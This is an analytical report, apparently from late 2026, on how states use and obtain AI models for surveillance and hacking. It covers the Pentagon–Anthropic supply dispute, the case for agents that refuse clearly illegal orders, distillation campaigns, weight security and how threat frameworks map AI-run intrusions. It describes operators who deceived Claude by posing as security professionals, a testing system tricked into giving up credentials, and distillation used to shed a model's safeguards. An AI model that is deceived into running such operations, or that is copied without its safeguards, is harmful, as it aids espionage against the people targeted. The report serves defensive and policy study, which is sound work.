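The government's case begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a department's budget, but neither can dismiss a private company's chief executive. The appeals court majority in Washington wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the technology's risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the practical argument that the military cannot plan an operation if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

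This problem has already arisen. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink's satellite internet to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Whether or not he was right, one businessman had made that decision for a country at war. People who welcome Anthropic's limits might not welcome a supplier's refusal to help enforce environmental law or defend an ally.

Suppliers reply that they do not claim a right to run the military. In his public refusal, Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic wanted to decide what it would sell, as other businesses do, and it argued that it knew better than its customer where the model was likely to fail. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" must also trust that the law will keep up with the technology. Warrants, for example, do little to limit the analysis of data that an agency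 already holds. A company that refuses to take part can limit misuse before any court considers it.

The argument from elections is weakest when the people under surveillance have no vote. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections, so Microsoft did not override their choice when it disabled services that Unit 8200 used. Foreigners whom US agencies watch abroad cannot vote in US elections either. Yet Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans, who have the best access to courts and elections.

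How much either argument matters depends on the market. When several companies sell similar models, a government can easily replace a supplier that refuses, so it is hard to call that refusal a veto. It is also a weak check, as OpenAI's quick agreement showed. If only one company had a particular capability, or if all of them refused together, both the check and the democratic objection to it would be much stronger.

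Declining to sell is different from interfering after the sale. A company that states its limits in advance leaves the government free to look elsewhere, but one that could secretly disable a model during an operation would be dangerous. On the evidence in Lin's ruling, Anthropic is the first kind of company. The Pentagon fairly objected to the suggestion that officers might have to telephone for permission, but it could have resolved this by ending the contract.

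### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that developers design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when the person in charge orders it. They are especially concerned about agents that work for governments. A ruler who wants to break the law has needed clerks, analysts and soldiers to help, and some of them refuse, resign or talk to journalists. Agents that obey every order would remove that obstacle. An office that replaces analysts with agents, as the Chinese religious-affairs desk apparently did, also has fewer people who might object.

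American military law offers a model. Service members must obey lawful orders and may generally presume an order is lawful, but they cannot excuse a crime by citing an order that a person of ordinary sense would have known to be illegal. An agent built on the same principle would carry out most instructions, including doubtful ones, and refuse only plainly illegal ones, such as instructions to forge evidence against an opposition candidate or choose peaceful protesters as targets for an armed drone.

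Claude's constitution, which Anthropic wrote for its general models, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It tells Claude not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. However, it does not fully cover some of the company's specialised models, so it may not describe how Claude Gov behaves.

The main objection is that someone must decide what is lawful. If the provider decides, its lawyers' opinions become part of how the government operates. If the executive decides, the agent will accept whatever the government's own lawyers have approved. Courts have more authority, but they may take years to settle a question. From 2006 a secret US court repeatedly approved the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. An agent that followed the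 secret court's rulings would have helped with an unlawful programme for nine years, while one that refused in anticipation of the later ruling would have defied a standing court order.

Agents also often lack the facts they need to judge whether a request is legal. Reading someone's messages may be legal with a warrant and criminal without one, and an agent can see only the documents its user provides. GTG-1002's operators got Claude to help by posing as security professionals, and an official could likewise falsely claim to have a warrant. A better design might require the agent to check the court's records before opening a private message. That would be simpler than asking a model to interpret constitutional law, but it would not help where the law requires no warrant.

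A rule limited to clear cases avoids much of the difficulty and could still stop some of the gravest abuses, but it leaves most disputes about surveillance unresolved. The government could test the agent in advance to learn when it would refuse, which would reduce the risk of a surprise during an operation. For disputed orders, the agent could pause and refer the matter to a named officer or an inspector, although even a short delay might be dangerous in combat.

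American suppliers now have a reason to hesitate before building AI agents that refuse to break the law. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, the motive for a restriction does not matter, so a secretary might treat even such a refusal as a supply-chain risk. Congress could remove that danger by requiring the government's AI agents to refuse a short list of clearly illegal acts. Suppliers would then be following a public rule written by elected legislators.

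## What can be done once a state runs its own copy of a model?

Contract terms, model refusals and audits matter only while a government depends on its supplier. A government that runs a model on its own computers can remove the refusals and does not have to tell any company what the model is for. Mali's interception platform already runs on local models. Outsiders can still make good copies harder to obtain, limit how much a state can do with one, and protect the people and networks it targets.

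### How a state gets its own copy

The cheapest way for a state to get its own copy of a model is to download one with open weights. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had adapted Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for collecting and processing military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not enforce it against people who already had the weights. The researchers used a small, dated version of Llama, and nobody has shown that the PLA put ChatBIT into service.

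Training a leading model from scratch takes engineers who are hard to hire and thousands of advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates has trained its own models through a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, which released the first Falcon models in 2023. A state with strong AI companies at home can instead get a model from one of them, by contract or legal order.

Distillation makes training cheaper. A developer sends many questions to a stronger "teacher" model and saves the answers. It then adjusts the parameters of its own "student" model to assign a higher probability to each word in those answers. After enough examples, the student handles new problems more like the teacher. The developer still needs a reasonably good model to start from and chips to train it.

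A state that stole a closed model would have an exact copy without having to train it. The copy would slowly fall behind because the state would not receive the company's later versions.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) from scores compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The research group Epoch AI estimated a wider gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

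A lag of six months means that today's best open model performs about as well as the best closed models did six months ago. Benchmarks measure this only roughly, since a model can do well on standard tests and still perform poorly inside an unfamiliar network. Raschka's figure also leaves out restricted models such as Mythos 5.2, so open models are probably further behind the strongest existing systems.

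The cybersecurity gap gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses with a better model than a state can download. It helps dissidents much less. The security bureaus in Anthropic's cases managed with ordinary models, so an open model that is half a year behind can probably translate posts and compile files well enough.

### The distillation campaigns

The gap might be wider without distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of harvesting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September, Anthropic had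 raised its count for Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges, though the new count covered a partly different period. The traffic may have grown sharply in the summer, or investigators may have found more of it.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and helped train the Qwen models |
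| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | The company sent some customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | The company forwarded selected customers' requests in the same way |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Staff gave up on Fable and moved to models whose safeguards they thought weaker |
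| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | The company replayed its customers' saved conversations through Claude |

Anthropic gave no totals for the other two companies it named. It said that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models and apparently collected the exchanges. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the companies with high confidence, but it competes with them, and outsiders cannot check its logs.

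The forwarded requests show that a state user may not know which model it is using. The customer whom Anthropic considers probably affiliated with the PLA thought Kimi was analysing the surveillance footage from Chengdu. Some of the cameras were outside PLA facilities, and the customer wanted to know whether the person filmed was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek also forwarded requests from someone working with data from an agency linked to Russia's Defence Ministry, and those requests exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Incidents like these give security services a strong reason to run models themselves.

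### The US advisory and the replies

Two days before Anthropic published its September report, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made a broader accusation. It says DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than government direction. The US agencies did not publish the evidence for either judgement.

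Some details in the advisory are doubtful. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, in August and September 2025. It also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mentions the older Opus models and not Fable. The agencies may have had other evidence for this claim.

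Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had already made the accusation about Fable in July, without presenting evidence. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between the release of Fable on 1 July and the release of K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

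Xian's point makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. Moonshot could still have used some of them, because Fable had been available for three days in June and developers often add such data in a short final stage of training.

Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented on the forwarded requests by 22 September. China's Ministry of Commerce responded for the industry, calling the US allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatening countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

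An Bo, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, disputes that distillation is central. An argues that the public evidence shows companies with too few chips finding more efficient designs, whether or not they also used the outputs of American models (冯 (2026), in *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责，商务部：美方指控于事无凭，于法无据*). Both explanations can be partly true, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed because the companies do not publish their training data.

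A distilled model appeals to states mainly because it gains the teacher's abilities without the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that such a model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even if the harvested exchanges contained little about either. DeepSeek used Claude to write censorship-friendly answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. Still, the accused companies are commercial firms, and nobody has publicly traced a state operation to abilities gained from distillation.

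### Can providers stop distillation?

Anthropic now summarises Claude's internal reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful, and it can require users it finds suspicious to verify their identity. Zhipu stopped targeting Fable, which suggests strong safeguards can protect a particular model. But Zhipu went elsewhere, and Alibaba had a second pool of accounts ready when Anthropic banned the first. DeepSeek's traffic rose from the 150,000 exchanges reported in February to more than 12 million in two weeks of July.

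The US agencies recommend that providers improve detection, share more intelligence with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the harvested data is less useful. The last measure is riskier because a researcher whom a classifier wrongly flagged would receive worse answers without knowing it, and so could not appeal. Refusing openly would be fairer, but a distiller would then know to change accounts.

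These measures mostly affect China, since few other countries have companies that can use millions of transcripts to train a leading model. They can slow a developer down but cannot remove what a model has already learned.

### Protecting the parameters from theft

The usual scale for judging how well model weights are protected against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report by the US research institute RAND. It has five security levels, each defined by the attacks it should stop.

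| Level | Attack it should stop | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
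| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it claimed protection against most non-state attackers, but not against sophisticated state programmes that target the company specifically. That claim is closest to RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND's levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, up to SL4 for one that could automate AI research, though a recommendation doesn't show that a company has reached that level. RAND expected protection against the most capable states to take years of work and help from governments.

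One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights fill 1.4 terabytes and the outgoing connection carries one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 16 days to copy them, which gives the company time to notice. The measure works less well against an employee with physical access to the machines, so companies also need to restrict and monitor their own staff.

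Insiders have already stolen AI secrets. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking files about the company's chips and data-centre software for China's benefit. The files did not contain model weights. No theft of weights had been confirmed up to December 2025, which is mildly encouraging, but a spy service that stole weights would try to keep the theft secret.

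Better protection matters most against China and Russia, which have the hackers to attempt to steal a leading model. A poorer government could not steal one protected at SL3 and has little reason to try when it can download a slightly older model. But if China stole a model and published it, every government could download it.

### Chips and rented computers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which has made training models there harder. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. But smuggling has weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

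Companies can also train models in a third country. US officials allege that Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand on Nvidia's GB300 chips, which it could not legally have imported into China (TechNews' *Kimi K3 遭白宮官員點名，蒸餾 Fable 並違規使用 GB300 訓練* (2026)). Export rules mainly cover shipments of hardware, so they are poorly suited to rented computing. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those who train very large models. The rule could expose careless customers, but it would not bind Thai or Malaysian cloud companies, and customers could evade it by using front companies, as they do with other identity checks.

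Anthropic and An draw opposite conclusions about chip controls from China's progress. If Chinese companies caught up through efficient design, the controls may be pushing them to innovate. Anthropic argues that the companies depended heavily on distillation, which takes chips when done on a large scale, so the controls are more useful than they appear. Smuggling is a third possible explanation, and would call for better enforcement.

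Chip controls do little to stop a state from running a finished model, whatever their effect on training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each, a common practice. A GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so one server with eight of them could hold the whole model and still have memory left to run it. Even a poor government could afford a few such servers, or run a smaller model on cheaper hardware.

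A single server can handle only a limited number of requests at once, however. One might be enough for a police desk, but an intelligence service that wanted a model to read a whole population's messages would need far more computing power. Chip controls can therefore limit the scale of surveillance in countries they cover, such as China, Russia and Iran. They do not constrain governments that can buy chips freely, or Gulf states with US licences.

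### A head start for defenders

Early-access programmes such as Project Glasswing can protect against hacking by any state, including one whose model no provider can see. Including the volunteers who maintain widely used free software also makes sense, because one fix can protect thousands of organisations.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the best public test of the underlying idea, a contest for automated security systems that ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The contest showed that AI can be used to repair software as well as to attack it, but the teams worked on selected programs under controlled conditions.

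Writing a fix for a software flaw often takes less time than getting everyone to install it. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a common software component. A US government review board later expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw. Six or seven months may be enough for a large bank or a browser maker to install fixes, but a provincial ministry with two IT staff could still be exposed when a comparable open model appears.

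### Protecting likely targets

The people and offices that states usually spy on can also protect their own accounts and devices. In 2019 Google and researchers at two US universities studied attempts to take over Google users' accounts. In that study, codes sent by text message stopped 76 percent of targeted attacks, and physical security keys stopped all of them. The study predates AI agents, but a key does not rely on the user recognising a fake message, so better-written fakes should not weaken it much. Organisations also have to control other ways of signing in, because the Russian group in Anthropic's report abused legitimate sign-in processes for cloud email.

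Phones need separate protection. Apple's Lockdown Mode switches off features that spyware often exploits. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in 2023 that the mode had given some targets real-time warnings of one attack with the spyware Pegasus. Lockdown Mode makes a phone less convenient to use, which is reasonable for an exiled journalist but probably not for most people.

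These defences work against foreign espionage and against governments that hunt exiles abroad, but they are much weaker when a state controls the telephone network. A Malian can encrypt a message, but Lakana 360 still records who contacted whom and can flag the use of encryption. A security key also cannot stop a Chinese bureau from reading public posts, so friends and groups may protect an exile better by publishing less about the exile's movements.

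### Accusations, sanctions and indictments

The strongest evidence that public accusations, sanctions and criminal charges can deter state hacking dates from before AI agents. In 2014 the United States charged five PLA officers with stealing American companies' secrets, and in 2015 China agreed not to steal such secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that break-ins by 72 suspected Chinese groups had fallen steeply. But the fall began about a year before the agreement, and FireEye thought reforms within the Chinese military had contributed. By 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

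Indictments can restrict individual spies even when they do not change a government's policy. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, in 2018, and a US court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. A prisoner exchange freed him in 2024. An indictment poses little danger to officers who never leave China or Russia, but more to contractors who want foreign holidays or clients.

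Surveillance vendors are more exposed to sanctions because they need banks, suppliers and customers abroad. In March 2024 the United States sanctioned people and companies behind the commercial spyware Predator, which seems to have interrupted the business without ending it. The security company Recorded Future saw Predator's activity fall after the sanctions and public exposure, but by September it had found new infrastructure for the spyware.

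The distillation dispute offers an early test involving AI companies. Alibaba's shares fell 4.8 percent after Anthropic's accusation in June, according to *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026). The company had also recently been added to a Pentagon blacklist over alleged military ties. Anthropic said the campaign had continued after an earlier White House warning, and its September figures extend into July, so publicity alone evidently did not stop it at once. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions or export restrictions against companies that secretly distil models on a large scale.

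In one of the quickest official responses, China's internet regulator summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had named in September and began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The regulator was concerned that Chinese users' data had reached an American company. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, notes that the investigation did not focus on Alibaba, which Anthropic accused of by far the largest campaign. An accusation can therefore have an effect in an authoritarian state if it embarrasses someone the state wants to punish, but it is unlikely to help a Uyghur journalist whom the same state is watching.

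### Should companies publish their models' weights?

Supporters of open-weight models value independence from providers and governments. When the US order of June 2026 took Fable 5 offline, customers around the world lost it overnight, which could not have happened with a model on their own computers. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open models, according to *模型“套娃”引发AI战，中国反指美国窃取* (李, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also defends the use of these models and says companies can run them safely in isolated environments, though he has a financial interest because Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models.

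Open weights also let outsiders examine a model. In 2025 CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's R1 on its own systems and found that the model wrote insecure code in 19 percent of ordinary tests. The rate rose to about 27 percent when the request said the software was for an industrial system in Tibet. Because the researchers ran R1 themselves, they could rule out the filters in DeepSeek's app as the cause.

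Open models also help defenders. A ministry can use one to study an intrusion without sending secret files to a foreign company, and a human-rights group in Iran can run one even though Anthropic and OpenAI do not serve the country. But a security bureau can use the same model just as privately, and the developer cannot recall the model if it turns out to be good at attacking power grids.

The harm from releasing an open model depends on what a state could get without it. China can train strong models of its own, so another open model adds little to its power. The same release may matter far more in a country like Mali, which has no AI industry. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them, because it found too little evidence of added risk. That finding needs updating because models at the time could not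 yet run most of an espionage campaign.

A ban by one country would also achieve little at present. The best open models are Chinese. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models in Raschka's comparison. If American companies stopped publishing weights, most governments could still download the Chinese model Kimi, and independent users would depend more on Chinese developers.

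Developers could instead delay publishing a model until defenders have had several months with one of similar ability. The delay would help against hacking, because software makers would have time to fix many of the flaws such a model could find. It would do little to protect dissidents, because a software update can't remove years of their public posts from a security service's files.

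## How well do cyber-threat frameworks describe state use of agents?

To prepare for attacks, software makers need a clear description of what attackers do, and AI companies need one to judge whether a model is safe to release. Security specialists have written several frameworks that provide such descriptions, but most of them were designed around break-ins by human hackers, so the frameworks describe GTG-1002's espionage much better than Mali's interception platform.

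### Frameworks for break-ins

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, introduced the cyber kill chain while working at the US arms company Lockheed Martin. They wrote about well-funded, trained attackers who spend years pursuing sensitive information, a description that fits state spies best. *Cyber Kill Chain*, a security wiki, lists the seven stages of such an attack:

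1. Reconnaissance: studying the target.
2. Weaponization: preparing a malicious file or link.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target.
4. Exploitation: triggering a software flaw or a mistake by a user.
5. Installation: establishing a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: directing the foothold from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: stealing data or doing whatever else the attacker came to do.

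An attacker has to complete every stage of the chain, so defenders can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Attackers also tend to reuse tools, so each attempt that defenders catch helps them recognise the next.

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK. According to Palo Alto Networks, its tactics are an attacker's reasons for acting, such as getting credentials. Its techniques are the methods the attacker uses. A campaign is a set of intrusions over a particular period with common targets or aims. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques in the October edition for office and cloud networks. Separate editions cover mobile phones and industrial equipment. MITRE compiles the catalogue from published reports, so it contains only behaviour that somebody has already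 noticed and described.

Neither framework shows which phases of an attack take the most time, skill or money. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa, Flynn and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reviewed more than 12,000 recorded cases of AI involvement in cyber incidents, reduced them to seven typical attack sequences, and looked for these bottlenecks. In a hypothetical 100-hour operation with 5 hours of reconnaissance and 60 hours of sorting stolen data, a model that does reconnaissance ten times faster saves 4.5 hours, while one that sorts the data ten times faster saves 54.

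DeepMind thought that existing tests of AI models paid too little attention to how attackers avoid detection and keep their access. GTG-20006 later used agents for both. DeepMind also concluded that the models of early 2025 were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough abilities on their own. That judgement was soon out of date, since GTG-1002 was running most of its intrusions through Claude by September.

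### Frameworks for attacks on AI and for propaganda

MITRE's second catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that an organisation's AI systems create new ways in that traditional security models do not fully capture. Many ATLAS tactics come from ATT&CK, with the victim's AI as the target. In the entry on reconnaissance, for example, MITRE describes an attacker who gathers information to tailor an attack to the models a victim uses. ATLAS would be suited to describing a case in Anthropic's 2026 report, in which a Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI vendor's testing system into handing over its credentials.

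*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) measures covert influence operations by how far their material spreads. Nimmo designed it to compare operations using evidence that other researchers can check, because investigators seldom know what the organisers wanted to achieve. Brookings, the think tank that published it, notes that the scale avoids having to measure changes in people's behaviour. In category one, the material stays within one community on one platform. In category two it reaches either a second community or a second platform, and in category three it reaches several of both. In category four it spreads to other media, such as newspapers or radio, and in category five celebrities or other prominent people amplify it. Category six covers operations that prompt a policy response or a call for violence.

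### Company thresholds and the EU code

AI companies also publish risk frameworks, which set out how capable a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks providers of the most capable models to do something similar. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Document | Main harms | Actors named | Where states come in |
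|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Novices, for known biological and chemical threats; nobody in particular for cyberattacks | No threshold of their own |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | People with basic technical training, then state weapons programmes with moderate resources | As weapon-makers and as thieves of model weights |
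| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | The same kinds of weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research | Actors with low to medium resources, for weapons | Mainly as thieves of model weights |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | The same kinds of weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Malicious actors in general | Not excluded, but the minimum list for security names only non-state outsiders and insiders |

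None of these documents completely excludes states. Three of the four would cover a government that used a model for a devastating cyberattack. The fourth, Anthropic's 2025 policy, treated cyber operations as something to investigate but set no formal threshold for them. None of the four sets a threshold for surveillance or political repression. Under the code, providers are to consider fundamental rights and privacy when they look for further risks, but mass surveillance is not among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

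The emphasis on weaker actors follows from the idea of uplift, the extra ability someone gains from a model. A rich state already employs virologists and hackers, so a model adds less to its abilities than to a novice's. This reasoning works poorly for surveillance, where a poor country's government may gain a great deal, as Mali's did.

The thresholds also concern very large harms. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A platform that records a whole country's calls may never cause a loss measurable in those terms. The companies instead deal with surveillance through their usage policies, which can justify closing an account but do not delay the release of a model.

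### Two cases compared

For the most part, the security frameworks fit GTG-1002's campaign well, because the group broke into other people's networks, and hardly fit Mali's platform, Lakana 360, because a state that already controls the telephone networks doesn't need to break in.

| Framework | GTG-1002's campaign | Lakana 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Kill chain | Most stages | Only the last stage, loosely |
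| ATT&CK | Well; MITRE lists 26 entries | Acquiring AI tools, and some forms of data collection |
| ATLAS | Partly, because the operators deceived Claude | No |
| Breakout Scale | Not an influence operation | Not an influence operation |
| DeepMind's framework | Both the phases and the analysis of costs | The analysis of costs but not the phases |
| Company thresholds | Cyberattacks, where a threshold exists | None |
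| EU code | Cyberattacks, if severe enough | None of the four listed risks |

MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* (C0062 in ATT&CK) attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" actor. This is more cautious than Anthropic's original claim, made with high confidence, that the actor was sponsored by the Chinese state. Its 26 entries range from scanning the targets to taking the data out.

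Even here, the frameworks fit imperfectly. The kill chain works best for attackers who send a malicious file, whereas GTG-1002 mostly attacked systems exposed to the internet and then used stolen credentials. ATT&CK also has no obvious place for the notes Claude kept for the group's operators. They come under MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026), but that technique mainly covers material that supports deception, such as phishing messages.

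The mapping also depends on who does it. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic investigators Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) counted 30 techniques in the same campaign, including techniques for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised system to others on the network. MITRE mentions lateral movement in its summary but lists no technique from that tactic.

In Mali, the consultant's use of Claude matches ATT&CK's category for obtaining AI tools. ATT&CK's mobile edition has techniques for collecting call logs, text messages and locations, but they generally describe an intruder who has compromised a phone or deceived a network. Lakana 360 takes such data from the operators' networks. If the intelligence service tapped any of these networks without the operator's cooperation, that step would be an intrusion, and ATT&CK would describe it well.

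An analyst could look for bottlenecks in surveillance as DeepMind did in hacking, but would need to replace DeepMind's phases with steps such as gaining access to data, linking records, choosing people and acting against them. Software engineering, for example, was probably an expensive part of building a national interception system, and Claude let one consultant do much of it.

Other surveillance cases fit the security frameworks more easily. The Iranian unit in Qom got its disguised add-on into people's browsers, a step close to the delivery and installation stages of the kill chain. Another Iran-linked user in Anthropic's report used public sources to compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces, including names of personnel from photo captions. This would count as reconnaissance in the kill chain, but the next step could have been a physical attack on a ship. The security frameworks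 are useful when a state has to break into something, whether its target is a foreign ministry or its own citizens.

### What a good fit leaves out

Guru and colleagues tested how much ATT&CK reveals about dangerous users by mapping the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 actions they recorded fitted ATT&CK's categories. But the number of techniques did not make GTG-1002 stand out. It used 30, while the median account used 16 and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

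Anthropic nevertheless gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100. The score adds the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so someone who built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Adding them gives such a case a score above zero, but the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It is also weak evidence that autonomy makes attackers more dangerous, because it already includes the model's contribution.

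Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, but they had the highest average score, at 56.4 compared with 46.8 for all accounts. ATT&CK can therefore help identify some risky behaviour, but it cannot show whether an agent chained the techniques together by itself. In MITRE's record of the C0062 campaign, 22 of the 26 entries describe something Claude did, but only one has a category label that mentions AI. Someone who compared only the labels would see little difference between this campaign and one by a human team.

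ATT&CK also does not record how people and agents divided the work. MITRE mentions that a person approved the results before the data left the network, but the framework has no field for who made a decision or how long it took. Without that information, an analyst cannot distinguish GTG-1002's operators, who approved each stage, from GTG-20006's, who mainly maintained an automated system.

Speed and volume matter even when each attack is ordinary. Suppose that defenders stop 30 percent of attacks at each of the kill chain's seven stages, and that the stages are independent. An attack then succeeds with a probability of 0.7 to the seventh power, or about 8 percent. A group that can attack only one organisation will probably fail, but a group whose agents attack 30 similar organisations can expect two or three successes and has a 92 percent chance of at least one. The kill chain describes each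 attack correctly but does not show how many there are.

The frameworks also assume that the victim will detect the attack. MITRE pairs techniques with the records that might reveal them. The records listed in its October revisions include logins, file changes and network traffic, which the victim's organisation usually holds. But Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 through activity on its own service. It noticed that Claude was reading far more data than it wrote, a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. Anthropic could also connect attacks on unrelated organisations, none of which could see the others' records. A framework could list the AI provider as a place to detect attacks, except when a state runs its own copy of the model.

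### Sophistication as a clue to who is responsible

Anthropic no longer treats sophistication as a sign that a state is behind an attack, and its 2026 cases show why. The French-speaking activist with the stolen API keys worked alone, using Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw against at least four websites. The activist also took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform. In another case, criminals collected access tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work.

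If AI makes advanced methods common, finding them in an intrusion becomes weaker evidence that a state was behind it. Suppose investigators start with odds of 1 to 4 that a state was responsible, or 20 percent. If state hackers are 20 times as likely as others to use such methods, finding them raises the odds to 5 to 1, or 83 percent. If AI makes the methods so common that state hackers are only twice as likely to use them, finding them raises the odds to just 1 to 2, or 33 percent.

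Technical skill is also a poor guide to how much harm someone can do with AI. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between an account's technical sophistication and the rest of its risk score. In a simple linear model, a correlation of that size means sophistication accounts for about 8 percent of the variation. The finding concerns an account's risk, not who runs it, so it does not by itself show that states have become harder to recognise.

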